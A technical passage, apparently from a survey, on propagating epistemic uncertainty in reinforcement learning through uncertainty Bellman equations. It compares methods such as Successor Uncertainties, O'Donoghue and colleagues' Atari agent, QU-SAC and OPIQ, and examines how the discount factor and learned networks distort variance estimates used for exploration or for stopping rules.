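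They tested the result on a tree in which one action moves up and the other ends the episode, with a reward only after L upward moves. Which action meant "up" varied at random from state to state. The agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random exploration, whereas Successor Uncertainties solved large trees. The values that Successor Uncertainties samples for going up at different states are correlated, because they include many of the same later rewards. A sample that favours going up at the first state therefore tends to favour it at the next one too. Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value networks on different parts of the data, also succeeded but needed about 25 times as much computation.

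Proposition 2 shows that correct variances aren't necessary either. Whenever the agent is uncertain about some value, there is another distribution of Q-values that has the wrong variances but makes the agent act in exactly the same way. This is possible because the agent's choice depends only on which action's sampled Q-value is highest.

Successor Uncertainties scored higher than the uncertainty Bellman equation on 43 of 49 Atari games. Its median score was 2.09 times human level, compared with 1.07. Janz and colleagues took the scores for the other methods from earlier publications instead of running them again. The scores for the uncertainty Bellman equation seem to come from its one-step version. They include a zero on *Freeway*; in the original paper, the one-step version also scored zero on that game, while a version that accumulated uncertainty over 150 steps exceeded human level.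 Successor Uncertainties also used one-step updates, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it leaves out the strongest form of the older method. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard test of difficult exploration, Successor Uncertainties scored 0 and the uncertainty Bellman equation scored 499.

We can't tell from game scores whether the estimated variances were accurate, and neither proposition is an objection to a rule that stops an agent when the variance at its current state is too high. Such a rule makes no random draws, so it doesn't need a sequence of independent draws to all point the same way. It also depends on the size of the variance, whereas Proposition 2 shows that this size is irrelevant to a sampling agent. If we multiplied every sampled Q-value by 10, the agent would explore exactly as before, but every variance would be 100 times larger and a fixed threshold would stop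 it in different places. The loop is a more serious objection to a stopping rule, because it makes the variance that the operator compares with the threshold wrong.

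## How does the discount factor set the size and reach of the uncertainty?

In the loop with one unknown reward, raising the discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.99 made the solution of the uncertainty Bellman equation about 38 times larger, with no change in the agent's data. γ has just as much influence where the equation's assumptions hold. Engineers often choose γ to help the agent learn, so an operator may get an uncertainty measure whose scale and range nobody chose deliberately.

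### Why the discount is squared

As in Sobel's equation, scaling a reward by γ scales its variance by γ². An uncertain reward k steps away therefore contributes γ^(2k) times its variance. *Mind Dreamer* points out that γ² is therefore not a separate setting to tune.

O'Donoghue and colleagues' proof has no discount, but they added γ² to their deep learning algorithm because deep reinforcement learning often discounts rewards even in tasks that end.

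### The total when every step is equally uncertain

Suppose an agent follows an endless route through states it never revisits. Each state has an uncertain reward with posterior variance ν, and the errors are independent. Every point on the route has the same future, so U = ν + γ²U, as in the loop. This time the solution is the correct variance:

U = ν / (1 − γ²)

Adding standard deviations instead gives √ν/(1 − γ). Here are both results for ν = 1.

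| Discount factor | Variance of the value, 1/(1 − γ²) | Its standard deviation | Sum of standard deviations, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 22 | 1,000 |

The last two columns are in the same units, and they differ by factors of 4.4, 14 and 45. This gap is the discounted counterpart of the √H error in the chain of ten rewards. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm avoids that error by taking square roots only at the end. It is easy to compare the wrong columns and underestimate the gap. When γ is close to 1, 1/(1 − γ) is only about twice 1/(1 − γ²), but the first multiplies a standard deviation and the second a variance.

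Diaz-Bone and colleagues deliberately use the larger kind of sum. Their exploration method, DEVOTE, uses the absolute value of its random-network error as novelty and passes it back with γ = 0.998, so a constant error of 1 adds up to 500. If the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1, their total would have a standard deviation of only about 16.

Another version keeps the sign of each error, so positive and negative errors can cancel along a path. If the errors are independent from step to step, the variance across the method's random networks is discounted by γ² per step, even though the algorithm multiplies only by γ. The version that uses absolute errors explored more widely in a maze and with a simulated running robot. An overestimate of uncertainty may do little harm if it only makes an agent explore further, but an operator can't read it as a standard deviation.

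### How far ahead the equation reaches

The multiplier 1/(1 − γ²) describes the size of the total uncertainty. Its reach depends on the weight γ^(2k) that the equation gives to uncertainty k steps ahead. This weight halves every 3.3 steps at γ = 0.9, every 34 steps at 0.99 and every 346 steps at 0.999. The weight on a reward, γ^k, takes twice as many steps to halve.

*Mind Dreamer*, which trains an agent on imagined states, calls this shorter range an "epistemic horizon" and argues that γ² keeps the agent from seeking distant states where its learned model of the environment is unreliable. This argument has some merit because the method adds a variance directly to a value when it scores a state. But the standard deviation of a distant uncertainty falls as γ^k, just like a reward. An agent that adds a multiple of √U to its values, like that of Luis and colleagues, therefore looks as far ahead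 for uncertainty as for reward. The discount also reduces the weight of predictions whether or not they are reliable.

The shorter range makes U quicker to compute. If the agent solves the equation by sweeping repeatedly through all the states, each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ². At γ = 0.99, about 229 sweeps reduce that error to 1% of its original size, compared with 458 for the ordinary Bellman equation.

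Luis and colleagues suggest an effective horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Those steps account for 87% of the variance on the endless route, so ignoring the rest loses little. A cut-off is much more damaging when all the uncertainty is in one place beyond it. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm follows a simulated trajectory of fixed length and sets the uncertainty after its last step to zero. A 15-step trajectory from the start of the 20-step corridor would therefore give zero uncertainty at any discount factor.

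### The corridor at three discounts

The uncertain room has a variance of 100 on entry, so with m steps left to the room, U is 100 × γ^(2m).

| Steps taken | Position | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of the corridor | 1.5 | 67 | 96 |
| 11 | Last step before the door | 15 | 83 | 98 |
| 12 | Door, now closed | 19 | 85 | 98 |
| 19 | Last step before the room | 81 | 98 | 99.8 |
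| 20 | The room | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The novelty score was zero in all of these rows except the last. Suppose the operators tell the agent to stop when U exceeds 50. At γ = 0.99, it stops before taking a step. At γ = 0.9, it stops after 17 steps, when U reaches 53. By then, the door has been closed for five steps.

The small variance at the start is still correct for an agent with γ = 0.9, because +10 or −10 in 20 steps' time is worth about +1.2 or −1.2 now, which gives a variance of about 1.5. But an operator who will have to repair any damage in the room probably doesn't discount it so steeply.

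The policy also limits reach, because U is zero at any discount if the agent plans to turn back before the room. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) gives a version of the recursion that replaces the average over the policy's actions with the most uncertain next action, which makes it an upper bound for every policy. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, this version gives 67 at the start even if the agent plans to turn back. It would suit an operator who doesn't trust the agent to keep to its plan, but it would also count every uncertain place the agent could reach, and only the discount would reduce the weight of distant ones.

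### When the first bound becomes informative

The discount also affects O'Donoghue and colleagues' bound through the local uncertainty, which contains Q_max², the square of the largest possible value. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, a discounted value is at most R_max/(1 − γ) in magnitude. So Q_max is 10 times R_max at a discount of 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999.

Suppose the agent has tried every state-action pair n times, each pair has |S| possible next states, and the rewards are known. The local uncertainty is then at most Q_max²|S|/n, and adding it up over an endless task gives

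U = Q_max²|S| / [n(1 − γ²)]

The variance of a value between −Q_max and Q_max is at most Q_max², which occurs when the value is equally likely to be at either extreme. The bound is therefore uninformative until n exceeds |S|/(1 − γ²), because for smaller n it is higher than Q_max², a limit the agent could work out without data. The table uses |S| = 2 and R_max = 1.

| Discount factor | Largest possible variance | Tries of each pair before the bound is lower | Bound after 1,000 tries |
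|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 11 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 101 | 1,005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 1,000,500 |

For the same data, the bound is almost a million times larger at γ = 0.999 than at 0.9. With 10,000 state-action pairs and γ = 0.999, the agent would need about ten million tries, spread evenly across the pairs, before the bound became informative. With two possible next states, calculating the local uncertainty directly from a Dirichlet posterior roughly halves the number of tries needed, but that number still grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ²).

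Capping the bound at Q_max² would keep it valid, but every poorly explored state would then have the same bound, so the bound could no longer be used to rank those states by uncertainty.

Zhou and colleagues' local uncertainty is much less affected by this problem, because it depends on the difference between the values of the possible next states. If an agent that takes a wrong turn loses three steps of reward before it gets back on course, that difference is about 3 at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, while Q_max² is a hundred times larger at γ = 0.999.

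### Why a threshold does not transfer

When an operator changes γ, rescaling the threshold by the change in 1/(1 − γ²) works on the endless route but not in the corridor. Comparing U at the start of the corridor with U on the route, where each reward has a variance of 1, shows the difference.

| Discount factor | Start of the corridor | Endless route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 67 | 50 |
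| 0.999 | 96 | 500 |

At γ = 0.99, a threshold of 60 stops the agent at the start of the corridor and lets it continue on the route. No threshold can do that at the other two discounts, because the route has the higher variance. All six numbers are correct, but the room is too far away to matter much at γ = 0.9, and hundreds of small uncertainties add up to more than one large one at γ = 0.999. Because the discount changes which situation has the higher variance, no conversion factor can adapt a threshold set at one discount for use at another.

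For a fixed γ, uncertainty reaches less far in real time when the agent makes decisions more often. At γ = 0.99, the weight on uncertainty halves every 34 steps, which is 34 seconds for a robot that makes one decision per second. If the robot makes ten decisions per second, it halves every 3.4 seconds.

### A separate discount for uncertainty

An operator might keep the agent's own discount for rewards and solve the uncertainty equation with a higher one. In the corridor, an agent with γ = 0.9 and an uncertainty discount of 0.99 would have a U of 67 at the start. This is the variance of the policy's value when rewards are discounted at 0.99. At the agent's own discount of 0.9, the variance is still 1.5.

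The operator's value may well be the right one for a stopping rule. It would be a poor choice for an agent that adds √U to its own value estimates, because √U is √67, or about 8.2, while the standard deviation of the agent's value is only 1.2.

The corridor is a simple case because all the uncertainty is about a reward. When transitions are uncertain, the local uncertainty depends on value estimates that the agent learned with its own discount. Suppose one of two next states leads to a prize of 10 twenty steps later, the other leads to nothing, and the probability of reaching the first has a variance of 0.05. The local uncertainty w is 0.07 with values learned at γ = 0.9 and 3.3 with values learned at γ = 0.99. If the operator uses 0.07 in an equation with a discount of 0.99, the result is not the variance of the value at either discount. To get a proper variance, the operator would need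 to learn a second set of values for the same policy at γ = 0.99 and calculate w from them.

A brief literature search found no experiment that varies only γ in an uncertainty Bellman equation, although one could exist in an appendix. Burda and colleagues' comparison of 0.99 and 0.999 is close, but it varied the discount on a novelty reward, which accumulates with γ. Diaz-Bone and colleagues list a single shared discount of 0.998. The one-step and 150-step versions of O'Donoghue and colleagues' algorithm spread uncertainty at different speeds during training but give it the same weight once learning has settled.

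*Mind Dreamer* varies a horizon setting, measured in steps, and leaves γ² in place. Across 20 simulated control tasks, the average score was 801 with a horizon of 5, 821 with 10 and 831 with 15, compared with 780 for the system it builds on. Between horizons of 5 and 15, the score rose from 344 to 446 on a hopping-robot task but fell from 474 to 437 on a two-link pendulum task. Many of the reported standard deviations are exactly zero, which is hard to reconcile with the five random seeds the paper describes, so these differences are weak evidence about the best horizon.

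## How do neural networks learn propagated uncertainty?

An agent that keeps a table of states can solve an uncertainty Bellman equation by repeatedly updating every entry until the estimates converge. A video game has far too many screens for a table, but a neural network can learn the solution by TD learning, with local uncertainty in place of reward, because the equation has the same form as the Bellman equation for values. Finding a local uncertainty to train on is harder, because visit counts are useless for game screens.

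### A second output for a game-playing network

O'Donoghue and colleagues built their method on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from screen images. Its network turns each screen into a list of numbers called features, φ(s). The last layer calculates each action's value as a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each action.

If the features never changed, fitting those weights would be ordinary linear regression, and statistics has a standard formula for the uncertainty of a regression's predictions. When the regression targets have a variance of 1, the variance of the prediction for action a in state s is

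φ(s)ᵀ Σₐ φ(s)

The matrix Σₐ summarises the features of all the states in which the agent has taken action a. Suppose there are two features and Σₐ starts as the identity matrix. After the agent has taken the action 99 times in states with features (1, 0), the formula gives 0.01 for another such state and 1 for a state with features (0, 1). For a state with features (0.9, 0.1), which resembles the familiar ones, it gives 0.018. The result behaves like the count-based score 1/n, but it also works for states the agent has never seen.

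O'Donoghue and colleagues use this as the local uncertainty. They add a second output to the network, which predicts U for each action, and train it as the agent plays. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates Q(s′,b) and U(s′,b) for every available action b.
2. It chooses the next action by Thompson sampling. For each action it draws a random number ζ from a standard normal distribution, and it picks the action a′ with the highest Q(s′,b) + βζ√U(s′,b), where β is a constant that sets the amount of exploration.
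3. It calculates the target φ(s)ᵀΣₐφ(s) + γ²U(s′,a′), leaving out the second term if the episode has ended.
4. It adjusts the second output to bring U(s,a) closer to the target.
5. It updates the value estimates by ordinary Q-learning.
6. It adds φ(s) to the record in Σₐ, and the agent takes action a′.

The two outputs describe different policies. Q-learning estimates the value of the optimal policy, while the target for U uses the action the agent picked, which depends on a random draw.

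The second output can't change the features, because the algorithm blocks its gradients before they reach the shared layers. This keeps the changing uncertainty signal from disturbing the value estimates, and it means the features serve only to predict reward. O'Donoghue and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a network that plays *Breakout* should learn to notice the ball and ignore the background, so a new background won't look novel. For an operator, the same property is a drawback, because if a warning light has never affected the agent's reward, the features may leave it out, and a state with the light on will then look as familiar as one with it off.

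O'Donoghue and colleagues list four ways in which the method departs from their proof, which they say put them "firmly in the territory of heuristic". The games contain cycles, the policy keeps changing, the local uncertainty is approximate, and the network doesn't solve the equation exactly. The formula also treats the features as known, although the network is still learning them, so Σₐ combines features from many stages of training.

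The size of U is arbitrary too. For rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and two possible next states, the original theory bounds the local uncertainty at about 20,000/n, which corresponds to a β of about 141. O'Donoghue and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.01. That was enough to steer the agent towards less familiar actions, but β²U at that setting isn't a believable bound on any variance.

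### Uncertainty that arrives late

TD learning moves information back one step at a time, as in Murphy's column of three cells. This is a particular problem for uncertainty, because the quantity the network must pass back shrinks with every visit.

Suppose the agent can now enter the room at the end of the 20-step corridor, all estimates start at zero, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. On the first run, the agent records a high local uncertainty in the room. This high value reaches the state just before the room on the second run and the start of the corridor on the twenty-first. By then, the agent has visited the room 20 times and knows it fairly well, so the estimate at the start of the corridor, which was too low for 20 runs, is now too high.

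To shorten this delay, O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested a version that adds up the local uncertainties over 150 steps before using the network's own prediction. In the corridor, every state would receive the room's uncertainty on the first run. The targets are noisier, though, because a sum over 150 steps depends on everything that happened in them. In both versions, the network has nothing to pass back until the agent has entered the room.

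### The Atari results

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on 57 Atari games. They trained each agent for 200 million frames per game, which took about eight days on a graphics processor, with three random seeds. The second output slowed DQN by only about 10%. They compared the method with plain DQN, which explores by occasionally taking a random action, and with DQN plus a novelty bonus. The bonus agent added 0.1 times the square root of the same local uncertainty to the reward at each step and still took some random actions.

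The table gives scores as a percentage of an expert human's score, after subtracting what an agent would score by acting at random.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 689 | 21 |
| DQN with novelty bonus | 77 | 473 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one step | 95 | 776 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150 steps | 126 | 440 | 35 |

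The 150-step version had the lowest mean score of the four, but O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that the means are dominated by a single game, *Atlantis*, on which agents can score many times more than a human. A score of 20,000% on one game adds 351 percentage points to the mean of 57 games, more than an agent could gain by going from zero to human level on all the others. One extreme score has little effect on the median. The 150-step version also had the highest score on 32 games, compared with 14 for the one-step version, 7 for the novelty bonus and 1 for DQN, with three ties.

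On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the one-step version learned to score about 500 points, enough to pick up the first key and reach the second room. With a slightly higher β of 0.016 and 500 million frames, the 150-step version reached about 3,000 points, close to the best results at the time.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from propagation. Unlike the one-step agent, the novelty-bonus agent added up square roots, mixed them into its values and explored with random actions. A Thompson sampling agent that used only the local uncertainty would have been a more informative comparison, but O'Donoghue and colleagues did not include one. The best evidence is the difference between the one-step and 150-step versions, which use the same local uncertainty and choose actions in the same way. The median was 95 for the one-step version and 126 for the 150-step version, which suggests that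 propagating uncertainty quickly to earlier states helps. With three seeds per game, and each score taken from the best of about 200 evaluation periods, small differences on individual games mean little.

By 2018, DQN was no longer the strongest agent of its kind. Several other exploration methods used improved versions of it, so O'Donoghue and colleagues couldn't compare their scores directly with the scores of those methods.

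### Learning the exact equation with an ensemble of models

The Atari agent's local uncertainty measures familiarity, not how much the possible next states differ in value. The exact local uncertainty u does depend on those differences, but calculating it requires a set of plausible environments and a value function for each. Luis and colleagues approximated both with neural networks.

The first step is to train an ensemble of dynamics models. Each model is a network that takes a state and an action and predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The width of one model's distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the models represents epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble serves as the posterior over dynamics models, with each member equally likely.

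The agent then generates short simulated trajectories that start from states it has really visited. Some of these trajectories use the same model at every step, and the agent trains one value function for each model on that model's trajectories. This matters because a real environment keeps the same rules throughout a run, so each value function should describe one consistent set of rules. Other trajectories switch to a randomly chosen model at every step. Switching is equivalent to drawing next states from p̄, the average of the models, and these are the transitions over which the uncertainty Bellman equation takes its expectation. The agent uses them to train a further network, called the U-net, towards the target

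γ²u(s,a) + γ²U(s′,a′)

with u clipped at zero. Finally, it adjusts its policy to maximise the mean of the value functions plus λ√U, together with a small incentive to keep its actions varied. The last part comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that the method extends. Luis and colleagues note that nobody has proved that the equation has a solution when states and actions are continuous, as they are for a robot.

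A variance can't be negative, so the U-net ends with the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), whose output is always positive. Training also penalises negative inputs to this function. Luis and colleagues found the penalty essential when rewards were rare, because without it the network could collapse. This probably happens because softplus is almost flat for very negative inputs. At an input of −10, its output is close to zero and its slope is only 0.000045, so training hardly corrects a network that has drifted there, even when it later encounters real uncertainty.

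Luis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that starts at rest, hanging down. The agent receives a reward only when the pendulum is close to upright, and a penalty for every push. Until it finds the reward, doing nothing seems to be its best option. They also added random noise to the pendulum's angle, at three levels, and ran each agent for 75 episodes of 400 steps with ten random seeds.

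Plain SAC, which has no dynamics models, soon learned not to move the pendulum. At all three noise levels, the agent with the exact equation learned reliably and did better than an agent using Zhou and colleagues' upper bound, as the theory predicts, because the gap between the two estimates comes from randomness in the environment. An agent that used the variance of the value functions directly had larger uncertainty estimates, explored too much and learned erratically. However, an agent that averaged the value functions and ignored their disagreement also did well, so much of the improvement over SAC came from having an ensemble of models.

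The results were similar on three simulated walking and running tasks, where rewards are frequent and exploration matters less. The exact equation did somewhat better than the simple average, and the direct variance did much worse. Luis and colleagues say they "cannot make broad claims" from these experiments.

When Luis and colleagues varied the number of models, a larger ensemble did not always help in the pendulum task. They suggest that when an agent has hardly ever received a reward, most of its value functions estimate every state's value as about zero. The computed uncertainty is then low because there has been too little information to make these estimates differ, and the policy may settle too early.

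### A stronger signal in QU-SAC

In an extended paper, Luis and colleagues introduced Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC), which replaces the exact local uncertainty with a simpler quantity, the variance of the value functions' predictions at the current state and action. They had found that estimates of w, the part of the local uncertainty that can't be negative, were often only about 0.001, which gave the U-net very little to learn from. Estimating w was also slow because it required a prediction from every dynamics model.

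In the corridor example, suppose half the value functions predict +10 for the room and the other half predict −10. Their average is zero everywhere in the corridor, so w is zero there. This is correct because the agent is uncertain only about the reward in the room. The substitute, however, is large throughout the corridor because the value functions disagree from the first step about what the agent will eventually receive.

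But this disagreement already includes all the uncertainty ahead. If the U-net adds it up again along the path, it counts the room's uncertainty once for every remaining step. Luis and colleagues state that, given enough samples, the result is an upper bound on the variance. They don't work out an example, but we can calculate one for the corridor. If γ = 0.99 and the value functions disagree by exactly the right amount, the estimates are as follows.

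| Steps taken | Position | Posterior variance | QU-SAC's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of the corridor | 67 | 1,377 |
| 11 | Last step before the door | 83 | 818 |
| 12 | Door, now closed | 85 | 751 |
| 19 | Last step before the room | 98 | 192 |
| 20 | The room | 100 | 98 |

The estimate in the room is slightly below 100 because the training target multiplies the local term by γ². Everywhere else it is too high, and it falls as the agent approaches the room. This may not harm exploration, because an exploring agent compares actions within one state, and continuing toward the room still has a higher estimate than turning back. But a rule that stops the agent when the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold would be most likely to trigger when the agent is far from the danger.

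QU-SAC also trains the U-net on a logarithmic scale, replacing each target z with log(z + 1) and converting the outputs back afterwards. This makes large targets easier to learn, but the network then learns an average of logarithms. If half the transitions from a state have a target of 0 and half have a target of 1,000, the average target is 500, but a perfectly trained network would give 31 after conversion. QU-SAC's estimate can therefore be too low in a state whose next step is random and too high at the start of a long corridor.

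### What QU-SAC achieved

QU-SAC seeks uncertainty when λ is positive and avoids it when λ is negative. Luis and colleagues tested it with λ = 1 on six simulated control tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for each action. They used five dynamics models and 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, with five random seeds. QU-SAC did best on four of the six tasks and best overall. On a pendulum task, the agents that ignored uncertainty did not explore enough to find the reward. An agent that directly used the variance of the value functions found it with only some random seeds, whereas QU-SAC found it consistently.

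Each value function already looks ahead under its own model, so their variance directly estimates uncertainty about the long-run value. The result therefore doesn't show that propagated uncertainty beats one-step uncertainty. QU-SAC propagates the variance a second time, which makes the estimate larger. With λ fixed at 1, a larger estimate encourages more exploration, which could explain the result even if the estimate is no more accurate. In the earlier pendulum experiments, Luis and colleagues had faulted the direct variance for being too large. The settings they list for QU-SAC's experiments don't include the exact local uncertainty, so these tests don't show whether it would have done as well.

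The second setting is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of data and can't try out actions. Such an agent tends to pick actions that the data don't cover and whose values it has overestimated. A negative λ lowers the score of actions with uncertain values. Luis and colleagues used λ = −1 on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, four for each of three simulated robots.

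To guard against overestimation, they also tried the common technique of training two value functions for each dynamics model and using the lower prediction. The table shows average scores over the 12 datasets, with five random seeds for each. The MOPO scores come from Luis and colleagues' own implementation of that earlier method, which subtracts a one-step uncertainty penalty from the reward.

| Method | One value function per model | Lower of two value functions |
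|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| Mean of the ensemble, ignoring uncertainty | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Variance of the value functions | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| QU-SAC | 70.4 | 70.2 |

With one value function per model, QU-SAC clearly outperformed the direct variance. Luis and colleagues conclude that a good uncertainty estimate might be enough for offline learning, without the extra safeguard. But about 85% of the total difference between the two methods came from the four datasets for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, where QU-SAC averaged 85.5 and the direct variance 48.1. On the four datasets for HalfCheetah, a running robot, QU-SAC was slightly behind, with 56.2 against 58.9.

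With the safeguard, QU-SAC's lead disappeared, and it scored slightly less than the agent that ignored uncertainty. Luis and colleagues think λ = −1 was probably too strong in this case, since the safeguard already makes the agent cautious and QU-SAC's estimates are larger than the direct variance. By the same reasoning, the direct variance might have done better in the other column with a λ further below zero. CBOP, an offline method that also estimates uncertainty, averaged 79.3 on the same datasets, according to its own paper.

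### A value function for novelty

An agent can also look ahead without an uncertainty Bellman equation. It can treat the error of random network distillation as a reward and learn a separate value function for it, as Burda and colleagues did for exploration. If e(s′) is the error at the next state, the target for this novelty value N is

e(s′) + γN(s′)

Suppose the error is 1 in the uncertain room and zero in the corridor. If γ = 0.99 and the error is counted in the state where it occurs, the discounted total at the start is about 0.82 when the agent plans to enter the room and zero when it plans to turn back. An operator would see the warning before the door closes, as with U. The total is also simpler to learn than the exact equation because it needs no ensemble and no dynamics models.

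The target has the same form as the one for U, but with a different discount and signal. If the error were a variance, using γ instead of γ² would weight an uncertainty k steps ahead by γᵏ, which is never smaller than γ²ᵏ. The total would therefore still be an upper bound wherever the solution of the uncertainty Bellman equation is an upper bound. If the error behaved like a standard deviation, γ would be the correct discount for each step, but the sum would overstate the effect of independent errors. The random-network error doesn't have to behave like either.

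A more important difference is that the error doesn't depend on what the agent could gain or lose. Two unexplored rooms can look equally unfamiliar even if one is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability and the other +0.1 or −0.1. They would have the same novelty value, but the variances of their values would be 100 and 0.01. An uncertainty Bellman equation can distinguish them only if its local uncertainty reflects rewards or values, as in Luis and colleagues' version with an ensemble. The Atari agent's local uncertainty is a generalised count, so it would give both rooms the same number if their features were equally unfamiliar. In this respect, the output that O'Donoghue and colleagues trained is closer to a novelty value discounted by γ² than to the posterior variance in their theory.

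The network needs a separate output for whichever signal an operator chooses. Each output of the Atari agent with a novelty bonus was the expected reward plus the expected bonus, so an operator couldn't tell the two apart. EUBRL's combined values have the same problem.

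## Why do learned uncertainty functions fail where there is no data?

Whichever signal is used, a network that learns from recorded transitions gets training targets only for the state-action pairs the agent has tried. It still outputs a number for every other pair, but the data don't determine that number. TD learning makes this worse because its targets include the network's own predictions. An arbitrary output for an untried action can therefore carry over into the uncertainty estimates for familiar states that lead to it.

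### An untried action in a three-state chain

We can work through a three-state version of the chain in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* by hand. The recorded data contains 10,000 episodes. In each one, the agent took action a in every state, moving from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 and then out of the environment, and received no reward. We want to evaluate a policy that takes a in the first two states and an untried action, b, in state 3. Action b ends the episode with a reward of +10 or −10, with equal probability.

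With γ = 0.9, the posterior variance of the value is 100 for action b in state 3, 81 for action a in state 2 and 66 for action a in state 1. Suppose the agent tries to learn these variances in a table, using the target ν(s,a) + γ²U(s′,a′), the same kind that O'Donoghue and colleagues' Atari agent uses.

When the agent trains on the transition from state 2 to state 3, the local uncertainty ν(2,a) is practically zero and the policy's next action is b, so the target is 0.81 × U(3,b). The only large local uncertainty in the problem is ν(3,b), but it would enter a target only if the data contained a transition that takes action b in state 3. The data contains none, so U(3,b) keeps its initial value. The table shows what the agent learns from three initial values.

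| State and action | Times tried | Posterior variance | Learned U, starting at 0 | Learned U, starting at 100 | Learned U, starting at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a | 10,000 | 66 | 0 | 66 | 656 |
| 2, a | 10,000 | 81 | 0 | 81 | 810 |
| 3, a | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, b | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

The estimate for state 1 is the initial value of U(3,b) multiplied by 0.81 twice, so another million runs with action a wouldn't change it. In a table this is easy to fix, because the initial value can be set to the prior variance, and 100 is the correct value in this example.

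The Atari agent could calculate a high local uncertainty for b in state 3, since its formula works for any state and action. But it adds local uncertainties only to the targets of state-action pairs it has visited. An agent that solves the whole equation from a posterior doesn't have this problem, because it includes a local uncertainty for every pair. Luis and colleagues' agent partly avoids the problem by training on simulated transitions, which can include untried actions. Its estimate then depends on whether its models disagree about what those actions do.

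When an agent explores, an uncertainty estimate that is too high tends to correct itself, because the agent tries the action and gets data on it. An estimate that is too low can persist, because the agent has no reason to try the action. If the agent instead uses the estimate to decide when to stop, an estimate that is too high can persist too, because the agent stops and collects no data that could correct it. If the estimate is too low, the agent goes ahead despite the uncertainty.

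### A high starting value does not last

An engineer can easily set a neural network's initial output to 100 everywhere, for example by changing a constant in the last layer. But training on familiar pairs changes weights that all pairs share, so it is hard to keep the output at 100 for untried pairs.

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of two features and both weights start at 100. A familiar pair has features (1, 0) and an untried pair has features (0.9, 0.1), so the output is 100 for both. Training moves the familiar pair's output to its target of zero by reducing the first weight to zero. The untried pair's output falls to 10, so it loses nine tenths of its prior uncertainty without ever being observed. That drop may be unjustified, because two doors that look alike can have similar features even if the rooms behind them are different.

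In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks whose last-layer biases started at 3. After a little training on a few data points, the networks gave very different outputs away from the data, and no one could have predicted whether a particular output there would be high or low.

They also tested DORA, an earlier exploration method that depends on a high starting value. DORA trains a network on a reward of zero at every step, starting from an output of 1. In a table, the output for a state-action pair would stay at 1 until the agent tried that pair, then fall as the agent became familiar with the pair and what follows it. The output would therefore act as a visit count that also covers later steps. But in an image-based maze, DORA's network soon generalised from visited pairs to unvisited ones, so its bonus fell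 to zero and the agent explored poorly. Raising the last-layer constant of an ordinary value network helped considerably in a simple chain but made very little difference in the maze.

### Adding optimism to the target

Rashid and colleagues keep the optimism outside the network. Their method, OPIQ, learns ordinary values and adds a bonus calculated from the number of visits, N:

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)^M

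The constant C sets the size of the bonus and M sets how fast it shrinks. With M = 2, an untried action gets the full C, an action tried once gets a quarter of it, and an action tried nine times gets a hundredth. The agent uses Q⁺ to choose actions and to calculate the next state's value in its training targets. A familiar state that leads to an untried action therefore has a high target, whatever the network predicts for that action.

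The usual novelty bonus, by contrast, adds something like 1/√N to the reward after each visit, so it raises only the values of actions the agent has already taken. Rashid and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, which pay 0.1 and 1. If both estimates start at zero and the agent chooses the worse action first, that action's estimate rises above zero and the agent keeps choosing it. Adding a bonus to the rewards it receives makes the problem worse.

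OPIQ was designed for values, but the same correction works for uncertainty. In the three-state chain, we can start the table at zero and add 100/(N + 1) wherever a target uses U at the next state-action pair. The target for action a in state 2 becomes 0.81 × (0 + 100) = 81, which is the correct value.

For tabular problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Rashid and colleagues prove that OPIQ's regret over T steps grows no faster than √(H⁴SAT) when M is at least 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the guarantee for the algorithm they started from, which sets its initial values high. Without optimism in action selection, regret can grow in proportion to T, because the agent may never find the better action.

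In the maze, only OPIQ found the goal in the main comparison, which also included random network distillation and an ensemble with random priors. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, OPIQ reliably reached 12 rooms, more than any other method tested, in a quarter of the usual training time.

An early warning depends on the optimism in OPIQ's target, which carries information back to earlier states. Removing this optimism made OPIQ worse and less consistent in the chain, but the agent still found the goal in the maze, where optimism in action selection seems to have made the larger difference. The experiments therefore support OPIQ as an exploration method more strongly than its optimistic targets as a source of warnings. OPIQ also needs a count for every state and action. Rashid and colleagues count simplified versions of the images, so the bonus disappears if an unfamiliar room looks the same as a familiar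 one after simplification.

### Adding a prior to the learned bonus

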